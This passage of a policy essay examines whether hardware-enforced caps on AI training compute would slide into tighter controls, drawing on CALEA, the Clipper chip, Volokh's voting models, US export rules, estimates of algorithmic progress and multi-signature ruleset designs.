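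The FBI's next attempt suggests how much the clause about replacement services mattered. From about 2010 the bureau wanted similar access to messaging services and social networks. CALEA did not cover most of them, so the FBI needed a new law, which Congress never passed. The FBI had obtained the earlier extension in 17 months, when a statute allowed it. The comparison is imperfect, because the internet companies were powerful opponents and Edward Snowden's 2013 disclosures about government surveillance made any new wiretap law harder to pass. Still, it is better evidence than most for a slippery slope that depends on an agency's discretion.

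Agencies can also withdraw their interpretations of a law. In 2024, Chinese hackers broke into American carriers' networks and reportedly reached systems used for court-ordered wiretaps. In January 2025, the FCC ruled that CALEA required carriers to secure their networks against such intrusions. Ten months later, a new FCC majority withdrew that interpretation.

### The Clipper chip

A government proposal from the same period failed almost completely. In April 1993 the White House announced the Clipper chip, which the National Security Agency had designed to encrypt telephone calls while letting police listen in with legal authorization. It worked as follows:

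1. Each chip had its own secret key. The government split a copy in two and gave the halves to two different agencies.
2. At the start of a call, the chip sent out a short block of data containing the key for that call, encrypted with the chip's own key.
3. Police who had authority to tap the call could obtain both halves, reconstruct the chip's key and use it to recover the key for the call.

Clipper was voluntary, and few manufacturers or private customers adopted it, even though the Justice Department bought thousands of Clipper telephones to start a market. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, showed that a user could forge the block of data in under an hour and so keep the encryption while shutting out the police.

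The Clipper case shows that a slippery slope argument can be right about what officials want but wrong about what will happen. Clipper's opponents had good reason to fear that a voluntary system would become compulsory. Government documents that the Electronic Privacy Information Center obtained in 1995 showed that officials had concluded in 1993 that the scheme would work only if the law required it, but they never got that law. The government kept pressing for access to keys, partly through conditions on exporting encryption, but largely gave up its restrictions on those exports in 2000.

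Reber, Nvidia's chief security officer, cites Clipper as a warning against kill switches in AI chips. He argues that it created central weaknesses that adversaries could exploit, and that the mere existence of a government backdoor undermined users' confidence. Both points apply to some designs for a compute cap. Someone who stole the keys for signing rulesets or licenses could interfere with many chips at once, and foreign customers might not believe assurances about who held those keys.

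The comparison with Clipper is misleading about privacy. Clipper was designed to let officials listen to private calls, so its central store of keys was dangerous even if everyone obeyed the rules. To enforce a compute cap, a chip only has to count operations, and it doesn't have to report anything. A malicious update might turn the guarantee processor into a spying device, but it would have to change what the processor does.

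Reber also says that the flaws researchers found in Clipper could have let malicious parties tamper with the software. Blaze's best-known result, however, was about users escaping the control. A similar flaw in a compute cap would let users exceed the limit, rather than let a stranger shut down a hospital's computers.

Clipper's commercial failure is weak evidence about whether a compulsory cap would fail. Buyers could choose a telephone without a Clipper chip, but if every leading AI chip had to enforce the cap, anyone who refused the cap would have to use older or less capable hardware.

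### If them, why not these?

Voters and legislators often extend a rule because they dislike an exemption. Volokh calls this an equality slippery slope and illustrates it with school vouchers, which parents can use to pay for private education. At first the state pays only for public schools. Policy A adds vouchers for secular private schools, and policy B includes religious ones. He divides voters as follows, again assuming that a change needs 55 percent support:

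| Order of preference | Share of voters |
|---|---|
| No vouchers, secular only, all schools | 10% |
| No vouchers, all schools, secular only | 20% |
| Secular only, no vouchers, all schools | 20% |
| Secular only, all schools, no vouchers | 10% |
| All schools, no vouchers, secular only | 10% |
| All schools, secular only, no vouchers | 30% |

A proposal to go straight to vouchers that include religious schools (B) gets 50 percent and fails. Secular vouchers (A) get 60 percent and pass. A later proposal to add religious schools also gets 60 percent, because the 20 percent in the second row would rather have no vouchers but prefer including religious schools to excluding them. As with the street cameras, some of A's supporters (here the third row) end up with the policy they like least.

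With these preferences, voters won't resolve the unfairness by repealing A. At least 55 percent must have preferred A to nothing for it to pass, so at most 45 percent (40 in this example) would support repeal unless some people change their minds. Courts, however, can resolve unfairness by striking down the original law. Volokh notes that if a legislature bans picketing outside homes but exempts labor disputes, a court will probably strike down the whole ban because it favors one kind of speech.

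A compute cap would invite this argument wherever it exempted someone. If only exported chips were capped, a French developer could reasonably ask why its American competitors' chips were not. Some Americans who oppose any cap might still think it fairer to cap everyone than to cap only foreigners. A military exemption would draw similar complaints, though most voters already accept that armies may own things that companies may not.

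Volokh describes a related slope, in which exemptions can collapse because they are hard to administer. A regulator that exempted medical research would have to decide whether a model trained on both protein structures and ordinary text counted as medical. After enough disputes, the regulator might find it easier to abolish the exemption.

A cap with one number for everyone avoids most of this, but developers could still dispute what the number stands for. Suppose one company needs 10^26 operations to train a model, and a competitor uses better methods to match it with 10^25. If the cap exists because of what large models can do, the first company can ask why it doesn't restrict the second.

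### Reasons without edges

Whether two cases look alike depends on the theory behind the rule. The economists Rizzo and Whitman, in *The Camel's Nose Is in the Tent*, give the example that an orange is like a banana because both are fruit, and a banana is like a cigar because they have the same shape, yet an orange is not like a cigar. They argue that slippery slopes in law and politics work mainly through arguments, because officials have to justify each decision and reuse the justification for an earlier one. To predict where a rule will spread, you therefore need to know which theory the people applying it hold.

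Their main example is Skokie, Illinois, which tried to stop a Nazi group from demonstrating in front of its village hall. In *Collin v. Smith* (1978), a federal appeals court struck down the village's ban on material that incited racial or religious hatred. The court reasoned that if officials could forbid speech because it caused "psychic trauma", they might also forbid speech that caused anger, unrest or dispute. These words have no clear boundaries, so each new case can seem close to the last one a court accepted.

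Rizzo and Whitman call this process a sorites with precedent, after the ancient puzzle in which removing one grain of sand never seems to stop a heap from being a heap. They also point out that a persuasive slippery slope argument can prevent the events that would test it. The Skokie court refused to take the first step, so nobody found out whether later steps would have followed.

A compute cap has a clear boundary, but the reason given for it may not limit what other controls it could justify. "Adversaries must not obtain American computing power" could justify almost any control on chips, and the United States has already used it to extend export rules from selling chips to renting them.

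In June 2026, two members of Congress introduced a bill to let cloud companies report suspected misuse by foreign adversaries. One of its sponsors, Josh Gottheimer, complained that adversaries were "simply renting what they can't buy", according to *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026). Renting a chip in Malaysia is nearly the same as shipping one to China if export law is about who gets the computing power, but different if the law is about goods crossing a border.

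In November the Commerce Department adopted the second view. Its new rule, which took effect on November 19, aligns controls on remote access with those on physical shipments, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). "Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI.

### Can an export rule become a training cap?

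The new rule requires a license to export advanced chips if the exporter knows they will go into a data center that provides "significant" computing to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide, puts the threshold at 12 million units of total processing performance. A chip's total processing performance is its speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 2,000 × 8 = 16,000, so the threshold is about 750 H100s.

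At half speed, 750 H100s would take more than four years to perform 10^26 operations. For a Chinese company that depends on one foreign data center, the rule works somewhat like a compute cap, although it limits the rate of computing rather than the total, and a license can lift it. The rule still covers the chips after they are sold, so it can apply when an overseas data center takes on its first Chinese customers, even if the center's current owner took no part in the original export.

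This is a substantial extension, and Morrison Foerster sees it as part of a long-term trend in which controls on advanced computing have expanded "in fits and starts" since October 2022. The rule also added license requirements for five more countries, including Brazil and Singapore. But it narrowed other controls by formally abolishing most of the worldwide licensing system that the Biden administration had announced in January 2025.

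None of this seems to give the government authority to cap training inside the United States. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 covers exports, reexports and transfers within a foreign country, not a chip that an American company buys and uses in Texas. The Commerce Department could perhaps make a compute cap a condition of exporting a chip, but it would struggle to use the same power to limit how large a model a developer trains in Texas. In June 2026 the department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models, which shows that it may read the law broadly. But foreigners can use a model offered online, whereas a training run can stay entirely within one country.

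Other existing laws also look inadequate for imposing a general domestic cap. President Biden's 2023 reporting requirement relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government collect information from industry. The act also lets the government direct scarce materials to national defense, and an administration might try to stretch that power to cover computing. The administration would have a harder time in court than the FCC did in 2006, because in 2024 the Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of ambiguous statutes. The Court has also required clear permission from Congress for rules of vast economic importance. A general cap would therefore very likely need a new statute.

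Nvidia supports legislation to explicitly authorize even the remote access rule, which is much more closely linked to exports. Companies usually ask Congress to authorize a rule only when they see some benefit in strengthening its legal basis.

An export condition could still make that statute easier to pass. A manufacturer might prefer to build one version of its chip rather than separate domestic and export models. Chips in American data centers would then contain the capping mechanism, unused until Congress authorized its use. Foreign customers and their governments would also ask why the United States restricted everyone but itself.

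A statute with a clause like CALEA's on replacement services would be a bigger concern. Congress might authorize a cap on "frontier training" and let an agency add any activity that served as a substitute for it. Companies increasingly improve models by having them generate and check large numbers of their own answers, and an agency could plausibly call that a substitute. Officials would then need only to make a finding to extend the cap, without another vote in Congress.

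### Would other countries copy it?

Castro made the imitation argument in *U.S. Policymakers Should Reject “Kill Switches” For AI*, published in March 2024 by the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that usually opposes heavy regulation of technology. He was responding to RAND and the Center for a New American Security, two other think tanks that had proposed operating licenses for AI chips. He argued that American policymakers would be outraged if a foreign government did this to products used in the United States, so they should not give the idea "even a veneer of legitimacy". He noted that U.S. officials were already worried that China might remotely disable connected cars and port cranes.

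The charge of inconsistency is fair. But American chips would lead another government to build a similar control only if it wants one, supplies a product that foreigners cannot easily replace, and is holding back because the idea seems illegitimate. That combination is probably rare. For example, a government willing to disable another country's cranes in a crisis would probably do so without an American precedent.

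Governments do copy one another's legal techniques, though. In October 2025 China announced that foreign companies would need its permission to export many products containing even small amounts of Chinese rare earths, metals used in magnets and electronics. The rule closely resembled American controls on foreign-made chips that rely on American technology. China suspended it a month later as part of a trade truce. The American controls probably influenced the rule's form more than China's decision to use rare earths as leverage, since China had reportedly held back shipments to Japan during a dispute in 2010.

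Wiretapping is a closer parallel because it involves equipment. In January 1995, three months after CALEA became law, European Union governments adopted interception requirements for telephone networks based on a list the FBI had helped develop. Manufacturers then sold switches with interception functions in many countries. *The Athens Affair* (2007), by Prevelakis and Spinellis, describes how intruders used such functions in Vodafone's Greek network to tap about 100 phones, including the prime minister's. The functions had arrived in a software upgrade, and Vodafone had not bought the system needed to use them lawfully. A control can therefore reach a country whose government never decided to copy it, because manufacturers sell the same equipment everywhere.

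China first responded to the idea of trackable chips with suspicion. On July 31, 2025, its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain the "backdoor safety risks" of the H20, a chip the company had designed to comply with American export limits. The Trump administration had lifted its ban on selling the H20 to China only about two weeks earlier. According to CTV News' *China summons Nvidia over backdoor safety risks in H20 chips*, the regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking and unnamed American experts who said Nvidia could already locate and disable its chips remotely. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors.

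The Chip Security Act was still a bill, so proposing controls was enough to damage trust. In August Bloomberg reported that Chinese authorities were urging companies to avoid the H20. But China also wanted its companies to buy Chinese chips, and the alleged backdoor gave it a convenient reason. The episode is good evidence that controls can reduce American companies' sales, but it gives little reason to expect other governments to build their own controls.

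Reber's statement came within a week of the summons, according to MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025), so Reber had to reassure Chinese regulators as well as discourage American lawmakers. Reber accepted optional software that monitors chips with the user's knowledge and consent, but compared a kill switch to a car whose dealer keeps a remote control for the parking brake. The comparison fits a license that the issuer can refuse to one customer, but fits a fixed cap less well, because a fixed cap is more like a speed limiter in every car.

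Nvidia has since partly changed its position on consent. On November 30, 2026, it announced that cloud companies outside the United States that specialize in renting out AI chips must use Fleet Intelligence, its tool for verifying where chips are. The tool already covered more than 100,000 chips. Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*, cites Bloomberg's view that the company was shifting away from its earlier opposition to tighter controls. Nvidia made the announcement a day before its chief executive was due to face Congress over reports that advanced chips had reached China, and that appearance probably explains the timing better than any precedent does.

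Nvidia introduced its location check for customers who wanted it, but within a year it was required for one group of them. This does not contradict Nvidia's earlier stand, because a location check is not a kill switch. The requirement also exempts American cloud companies, so foreign ones can now make their own argument for equal treatment.

In *This Chip will Self-Destruct*, Kellerman is less concerned with other countries copying the United States than with American power. He argues that tracking chips and being able to disable them would give the United States enormous influence over other countries, because American companies design most of the world's AI chips. He borrows the idea of weaponized interdependence from the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, who showed how states that control a hub in an economic network can use it to coerce others. Few countries control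 a comparable hub, so few could copy the United States, and most would have to submit or find another supplier.

Kellerman adds that the power would fade if China or Europe built good alternatives. That would limit how long Washington could abuse a cap, but also how long the cap could prevent dangerous training, since developers who wanted to avoid it would buy the alternatives. Europe seems unlikely to provide them soon. It wants to make 20 percent of the world's chips by 2030, but the forecast Kellerman cites is 11.7 percent.

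## Leaky caps and the pressure to tighten them

A compute cap would have leaks, such as developers buying uncapped chips abroad. Leaks matter to the slippery slope argument because people, including some who never wanted the rule, often respond to a failing rule by making it harsher.

### Contempt for the law

Volokh calls this an enforcement need slippery slope. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Enforcement Need Slippery Slopes* illustrates it with a place where marijuana is legal. Policy A is a ban that the police enforce lightly, and policy B adds intrusive searches and strict penalties. A change again needs 55 percent support, and the voters divide in the same proportions as they did over school vouchers:

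| Order of preference | Share of voters | No ban to strict ban | No ban to weak ban | Weak ban to strict ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No ban, weak, strict | 10% | Against | Against | Against |
| No ban, strict, weak | 20% | Against | Against | For |
| Weak, no ban, strict | 20% | Against | For | Against |
| Weak, strict, no ban | 10% | For | For | Against |
| Strict, no ban, weak | 10% | For | Against | For |
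| Strict, weak, no ban | 30% | For | For | For |
| Total in favor | | 50% | 60% | 60% |

A strict ban fails if someone proposes it at the start, but the weak ban passes, and strict enforcement then passes too. The 20 percent in the second row decide the outcome. They think the ban is slightly unwise, but also that a law everyone ignores teaches people to ignore other laws. (If they thought the ban was terrible, they would be glad to see people ignore it.) Once the strict ban (B) is in force, only 50 percent would vote to make marijuana legal again, so B stays.

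The same slide happens even if the swing group is tiny. For example, 54 percent of voters could have the preferences in the last row, 42 percent those in the first, 2 percent those in the second, and 2 percent those in the third.

Volokh's real example is William Howard Taft, who opposed Prohibition before it began because he thought it would be nearly impossible to enforce. Once it was law, he was willing to uphold warrantless wiretaps to enforce it.

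Two of the factors that Volokh thinks strengthen this effect apply well to a compute cap. A ban drives out law-abiding people first, so the people who still break it attract less sympathy. Universities and established companies would obey a cap, so the typical violator would be a smuggler or a secretive laboratory. Political leaders also look weak if they retreat from a law that people are flouting, but determined if they step up enforcement.

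### A leak that needs no lawbreakers

Unlike a marijuana ban, which leaks because people break it, a compute cap would leak even if everyone obeyed it, because developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with fewer operations. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026), Anson Ho compares two OpenAI models that took the same amount of training compute, GPT-3 from 2020 and gpt-oss-20b from 2025. The newer one does substantially better on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. Researchers call this kind of improvement algorithmic progress, although Ho thinks much of it comes from better training data.

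Suppose the compute needed to reach a given capability halves every T months. A government that starts with a cap of 10^26 operations and wants to hold capability constant must then set the cap after t months at

C(t) = 10^26 × 2^(−t/T).

The cap falls tenfold every 3.3T months, because 2^3.3 is about 10.

The newest estimate is a 2.5-fold improvement a year, or a T of about nine months, which Tadepalli (2026) gets by pooling four earlier estimates in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*. It mainly reflects the cost of running finished models, whereas a cap limits training. For training, the newest estimate is Ho's best guess of tenfold a year, which makes T about 3.6 months. At that rate, a cap that started at 10^26 in January 2027 would have to fall to 10^25 by January 2028 and 10^24 by January 2029. By October 2029, it would bind someone with 16 H100s, which cost about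 $500,000 in 2025.

Other estimates vary widely. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts the improvement at sixfold a year. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* puts it at only 1.6-fold, with the data and model size held fixed. The highest of these estimates comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group that wants governments to be able to halt AI development. Its *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) tracks the cheapest model to reach each level of capability. It reports improvements of 16-fold to 60-fold a year and forecasts about 20-fold for the year ahead.

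The table shows when a constant-capability cap starting in January 2027 would first restrict clusters of three sizes, if their owners ran them for four months at half speed.

| Estimate | Yearly improvement | T | 100 H100s | 16 H100s | One H100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach | 1.6-fold | 18 months | 2036 | 2040 | 2046 |
| Tadepalli | 2.5-fold | 9 months | 2032 | 2034 | 2037 |
| Ho and colleagues | 6-fold | 4.6 months | 2029 | 2030 | 2032 |
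| Epoch AI | 10-fold | 3.6 months | 2029 | 2029 | 2031 |
| MIRI | 20-fold | 2.8 months | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 |

Newer chips are faster than the H100, so a small cluster bought in 2030 would reach the limit sooner than these dates suggest.

The hardware would also arrive late. If capped chips take at least 3.7 years to displace older ones at the frontier, a government that wanted to hold capability at the level 10^26 operations can achieve in January 2027 would have to start with a cap below 10^26. At Ho's rate, the cap would have to start at about 2 × 10^22 operations, which two H100s could perform in four months. At Tadepalli's rate, it would start at about 3 × 10^24, which about 330 H100s could perform in the same time.

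### Would the algorithms keep improving under a cap?

These estimates are uncertain. Developers rarely publish their training compute, and capability tests quickly become too easy to be useful for comparing models over many years. Ho reports that one common method, drawing a line through a handful of models, sometimes gives absurd results, such as 30,000-fold a year. His own 80 percent interval runs from twofold to 50-fold a year, which puts the date for 16 H100s between August 2028 and the spring of 2036.

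All of them describe a period in which the largest training runs were growing fast, and a cap would stop that growth. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) gives a reason to think this matters. It attributes most of the progress between 2017 and 2023 to just two changes: replacing an older kind of neural network, the LSTM, with the transformer, and striking a better balance between model size and data. Both pay off more in larger runs. In the experiments, the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the LSTM at 10^15 operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. If runs stopped growing, gains of this kind would stop growing too. (The conclusion about frontier models involves extrapolating these small experiments by about five orders of magnitude.)

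Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, is more doubtful that a cap would slow algorithmic progress. He cataloged 36 improvements used in two large models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Developers could still have come up with half of them under a cap equal to the compute used to train GPT-2, a 2019 model, or with only eight H100 chips.

Both findings could be right. An idea can take little compute to invent and still improve efficiency mainly in large training runs, so the number of inventions that could still be made under a cap is a poor guide to how much efficiency a capped industry would gain.

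Distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger "teacher" model, would probably also slow down. It can save a lot of compute. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 percent of its teacher's capabilities and needed 3 percent of the compute. But under a cap nobody could legally train a bigger teacher, so the savings would shrink once developers had copied the best existing models.

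For these reasons a cap would probably have to fall more slowly than tenfold a year. The main reason to expect a faster fall is that AI systems are doing more of the research. In 49 percent of Tadepalli's simulations, this made progress accelerate without more computing hardware, though he warns against reading that figure as a probability. Even at his slower estimate of current progress, the cap would reach 16 H100s in about seven years.

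### Other ways around a cap

Spreading a training run over several sites would not help an operator whose chips all have guarantee processors, because the log of operations travels with the data, but it could help someone with many small clusters of ordinary chips. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) describes how governments might respond. They could limit the memory of unmonitored clusters, lower the cluster size at which monitoring begins, ask internet providers to look for suspicious data transfers, or involve intelligence agencies. Each measure would extend control to people or equipment that the original cap did not cover.

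Developers can also improve a model after its main training run. A guarantee processor could count any further training, but a model can also give better answers when its user lets it work on a problem for longer, which a cap on training doesn't limit. Barnett thinks governments might then have to monitor the running of models. That would affect many more people, since a frontier model may need 10,000 to 100,000 processors to train but only a few to run.

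Chips made before the cap would keep working too. Their share of the total would shrink as capped chips became more common, but *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* points out that the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips, not their share (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). A thousand old H100s can do as much in 2032 as they could in 2026, and more with better algorithms.

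Gaming processors are the most politically awkward leak. According to O'Gara and colleagues, high-end AI chips for data centers made up less than 0.00025 percent of all chips produced as of 2023, so rules on those chips can leave almost everyone else alone. They argue that controls should concentrate on the few frontier developers because this is more practical and more desirable than governing startups and academics. Rules on gaming processors would lose that advantage because they would affect many more people.

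In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) list possible measures that include limiting sales of personal computers and gaming processors and requiring monitoring of some of them. They judge that the technology lacks even working prototypes. They hope to exempt consumer computers unless dangerous models have already spread or have become very cheap to train.

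### A treaty designed to hold capability still

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues at MIRI shows what a serious attempt to freeze capability might involve. It would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP, a hundredth of the 10^26 threshold in the American reporting rule. That is about a third of the 3 × 10^24 FLOP used to train DeepSeek-V3, which was near the state of the art in 2025. The treaty would also prohibit adding more than 10^23 FLOP of training to an existing model.

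Training runs below 10^22 operations would need no permission. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and could use only techniques on an official list. Any cluster with more computing power than sixteen H100s, which can perform 10^22 operations in about a week, would have to move to a declared facility and accept monitoring. Smaller clusters could stay where they were. The treaty's technical body could grant exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars.

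In an emergency, the head of the technical body could immediately change the training limits or the cluster-size threshold for up to 30 days. After that, the change would lapse unless the treaty's executive council, initially the United States and China, approved it.

Scher and colleagues discuss the falling-cap problem. Using an older estimate of threefold progress a year, they note that the size of cluster needing monitoring would have to shrink threefold a year too, from 16 H100s to a single chip in about two and a half years. Ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous, but Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor them and think it would be wrong to try.

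They propose banning research that makes general AI more capable, so that the algorithms stop improving. Governments would interview researchers, protect whistleblowers and gather intelligence to check that the ban was working. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills. Barnett thinks some restrictions of this kind would probably be necessary to hold back AI for more than a few months.

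This changes which fears about a cap look reasonable. The chips would be poorly suited to policing what research is for, but a government determined to keep a cap effective might police research by other means. The more effective that policing was, the less the government would need to lower the threshold.

Other writers also expect the controls to tighten. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) would let an international agency lower the limit to compensate for better algorithms. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) concludes that the amount of monitored computing must either grow or be large from the start. Barnett writes that once a dangerous model needs less compute than the threshold allows, the threshold "must be lowered".

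Most of these proposals come from people who want the power to halt AI development, and several come from the same institute. They recommend strict measures openly and in advance, so they are not examples of anyone sliding from a mild cap to a harsh one. The people who most want to hold capability constant say that a fixed compute cap cannot do it, which is good evidence that it can't. Their proposals are only weak evidence that governments will adopt that goal.

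### When the number can stay where it is

A government that only wants to slow progress at the frontier does not need to lower its cap. Ho and colleagues found that the capabilities of the best models rose by about 0.55 units a year on their scale, and estimated that better algorithms alone would add about 0.3 units a year if training compute stayed fixed. On those figures, a fixed cap would cut the pace of progress by almost half. Their range for the contribution of algorithms is wide, from 0.1 to 0.5 units a year, but a fixed cap would slow progress even at the top of that range.

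Two rival states could also keep a fixed limit if they mainly wanted to stop each other from getting ahead through enormous training runs. Better algorithms would make both sides' models more capable without giving either side a reason to think the other had cheated.

The EU's unchanged threshold shows that regulators can tolerate this kind of erosion. At Tadepalli's rate, a regulator trying to hold capability constant would have cut the threshold about 16-fold since December 2023. Pressure to tighten an actual cap on training compute would be greater, because crossing the EU's threshold only triggers extra duties.

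A government could also come to expect the cap to prevent harm rather than delay it. Suppose legislators adopted a cap to slow AI development, and three years later someone used a model trained well below it to design a dangerous virus. Few politicians would want to explain that the law was only meant to delay such misuse.

### Does futility stop governments?

If Petrie and colleagues are right that determined people will always find uncapped chips, lowering a cap to 10^22 operations would be largely futile. It would restrict the honest owner of a few capped chips but not someone with a room full of old gaming processors. A sensible government would therefore stop lowering the cap well before that point.

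Governments sometimes respond to a failing rule by increasing the penalties. In 1929, with Americans openly ignoring Prohibition, Congress raised the maximum prison term for a first offense of selling alcohol from six months to five years. Repeal came four years later. By contrast, the United States loosened its export controls on fast computers by raising the speed threshold once ordinary desktop machines exceeded it. Governments seem to abandon many unworkable controls eventually, but they may try harsher enforcement first, and the people punished in the meantime gain little from a later repeal.

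Capped chips could make a futile step more tempting. Lowering the cap takes a few signatures, while finding stockpiles of old processors takes detectives, informants and cooperation from other countries. An official who had to do something after an incident might lower the cap even if the dangerous model came from uncapped hardware.

Whether an unreliable measure is worth adopting also depends on the harm it could prevent. Catching one bootlegger in ten does little to stop people drinking. But if officials believed that a single small training run could lead to mass deaths, they might reasonably think it worth preventing even half of such runs. In the cost model, v would be so high that an expensive and unreliable measure could still pass.

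More people would oppose the cap as it fell. A limit of 10^26 affects a few very rich companies, whereas rules covering gaming processors would affect universities, small businesses and millions of people who play video games. I expect this opposition to limit further tightening more than futility would, since politicians notice angry voters sooner than they notice that a policy isn't working.

### How it compares with the other mechanisms

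For a cap intended to hold capability constant, this mechanism looks stronger than the more familiar ones. Sunk investment leads to expansion only if someone wants to justify the spending or enlarge an agency. Shifted baselines require people to grow used to controls, and precedent requires a court or legislature to accept an analogy. A leaky cap creates pressure without any of these, because the reason for adopting the cap is also a reason for lowering it. The sharp line between 10^26 and 10^24 operations does little to prevent tightening when a model trained with 10^25 operations next year can match one trained with 10^26 this year. The United States tightened its rules on AI chips in 2023 in response to a leak.

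Most of the pressure to tighten a leaky compute cap would probably come from people who supported the cap and wanted it to keep working. The voters in Volokh's example disliked a law but were outraged that others evaded it, and few people are likely to feel that way about a compute cap.

A cap that works on the largest developers gives governments a new reason to restrict small clusters, because it makes those clusters the most likely source of a dangerous model. Without a cap, the largest developers would soon be far ahead of anything a small cluster could train, so restricting small clusters would do little to keep dangerous models from existing. This is a reply to the objection that people who fear capable AI so much might demand strict controls with or without a cap, in which case the cap would not have caused those controls.

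A successful cap could also make some intrusive controls less necessary. Barnett argues that once a catastrophically dangerous model exists, governments would have to control the few chips needed to run it, which would be much harder than preventing its training. Someone who mainly fears officials watching what ordinary computers run could therefore reasonably favor a cap, though anyone more worried about limits on small-scale training has good reason to oppose one unless the law makes it hard to lower the threshold as algorithms become more efficient.

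## Design and legal limits on later expansion

People who want to cap AI training but fear what might follow can try to make later steps harder. Volokh suggests two ways to do this. The government can make a later step more expensive, for example by buying street cameras that don't work with face-recognition software. Or a constitution can forbid the later step, as a right to own guns would forbid a total ban while still allowing registration.

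Both remedies can also help A to pass. In the street camera example, A needed 55 percent of the vote and won 56, including 14 points from people who disliked B. If two points' worth of voters had rejected A because they feared B, the city would have had no cameras. Incompatible cameras would have reassured them, because B would again have required new equipment and won only 42 percent. Volokh cites the US Constitution as a real case. Its supporters offered checks and balances, and eventually the Bill of Rights, to people who feared that a small federal government would become a powerful one. The government did become powerful, but he thinks the Constitution probably slowed the process.

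Reassurance about later expansion matters most when the first measure does only modest good. Volokh notes in *Being Alert to the Slippery Slope Risk* that gun registration seems to reduce crime only slightly, so even a small chance that it leads to confiscation could reasonably turn gun owners against it.

An entrenched right can also undo the measure it was meant to make acceptable, because judges and voters may later read the right more broadly. Montana's 2025 "right to compute" law lets the state restrict the lawful use of computing resources only where necessary for a compelling government interest. A similar right in the US Constitution might persuade doubters to accept a cap of 10^26 operations, but a court might later use it to strike the cap down. Montana's law would not stop a federal cap, since federal law overrides state law.

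### Fixing the threshold in the circuit

A chip with a permanent threshold would be the equivalent of an incompatible camera. The manufacturer would build a cap of 10^26 operations into the circuit, and the chip could not accept a different one. To lower the cap, a government would have to order new chips and wait years for them to replace the old ones. This restores the delay that an updatable cap removes, and it keeps officials from quickly lowering the cap in response to a leak. A permanent threshold offers much less protection against precedent or shifted baselines, because legislators could grow used to a cap of 10^26 and require 10^24 in the next generation of chips.

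*Resourced Authority* (2026), a proposal for governing AI agents, combines adjustable licenses with a fixed hardware limit. An authority signs licenses that each contain a computing budget and an expiry date, and the chip enforces a maximum that no license can exceed. The maximum protects other people if a license allows too much computing. A chip owner who fears a slippery slope is worried about licenses becoming too restrictive, and preventing that would take a fixed minimum.

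The main drawback of a fixed rule is that nobody can correct it. If someone found a way to hide operations from the counter, every chip already sold would keep the flaw. Better algorithms would also let developers do more under the same cap. Some engineers want adjustable controls for another reason. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) argues that static limits on a whole chip don't suit anyone who wants to run frontier models, and favors chips that normally run at full speed and slow down only when necessary.

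### Signatures from rival states

An updatable cap can still be hard to tighten if governments with opposing interests all have to agree. In Aarne and Petrie's basic arrangement, every member of a small group of approvers, probably major states or blocs, must sign a new ruleset. The manufacturer would load the approvers' public keys into the guarantee processor during assembly. Any approver could veto a change by refusing to sign.

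A veto works best against expansions that serve one government or agency. An American regulator that wanted a larger role or sought to stretch a precedent would have to persuade China first. A veto works less well against pressure to expand the controls when better algorithms weaken the cap, because those algorithms might worry all the approvers at once.

The alternative is to require k of n votes to approve a ruleset. A state can then block a change alone only if it holds more than n − k votes. For example, if approval takes seven of ten votes, a state needs four to block it. Aarne and Petrie point out that a coalition could throttle a type of chip or model used mainly in a state without a veto. They therefore expect major states to insist on a veto, and suggest that smaller states could share one.

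To protect chip owners, a design should require many signatures to tighten the ruleset but only one to issue the operating license that keeps a chip running. If four states must all sign a license, any one of them can shut the chip down by refusing, whereas if one signature is enough, a shutdown requires all four to refuse.

Vetoes also block needed changes. Aarne and Petrie note that the approver most willing to accept risk would determine how cautious the whole system was, and that agreement would take longer with more approvers. In a worse case they describe, a state could secretly find a flaw that freed its own chips from the rules, then veto the repair while its rivals remained bound. They think this possibility could make the arrangement unacceptable to key states.

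An easier procedure for ordinary changes could also weaken the veto. Petrie and Aarne suggest requiring fewer signatures to change a parameter. If the threshold counted as a parameter, the change many opponents fear most would need fewer signatures. One agreement to relax the signature requirement would also make every later change easier.

### When a ruleset expires

Each ruleset in the basic arrangement would last about three months, though the first versions might last only one month so that engineers could fix bugs quickly. The chip would lock if its owner had not installed a new ruleset before the old one expired.

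An expiry date on the chips' ruleset can lead to tighter restrictions. When a restrictive law expires, people can do what it prohibited, but chips stop working when their ruleset expires. An approver whose signature is necessary for renewal can therefore threaten to let everyone's chips lock unless the others accept its demands, which might include a lower cap.

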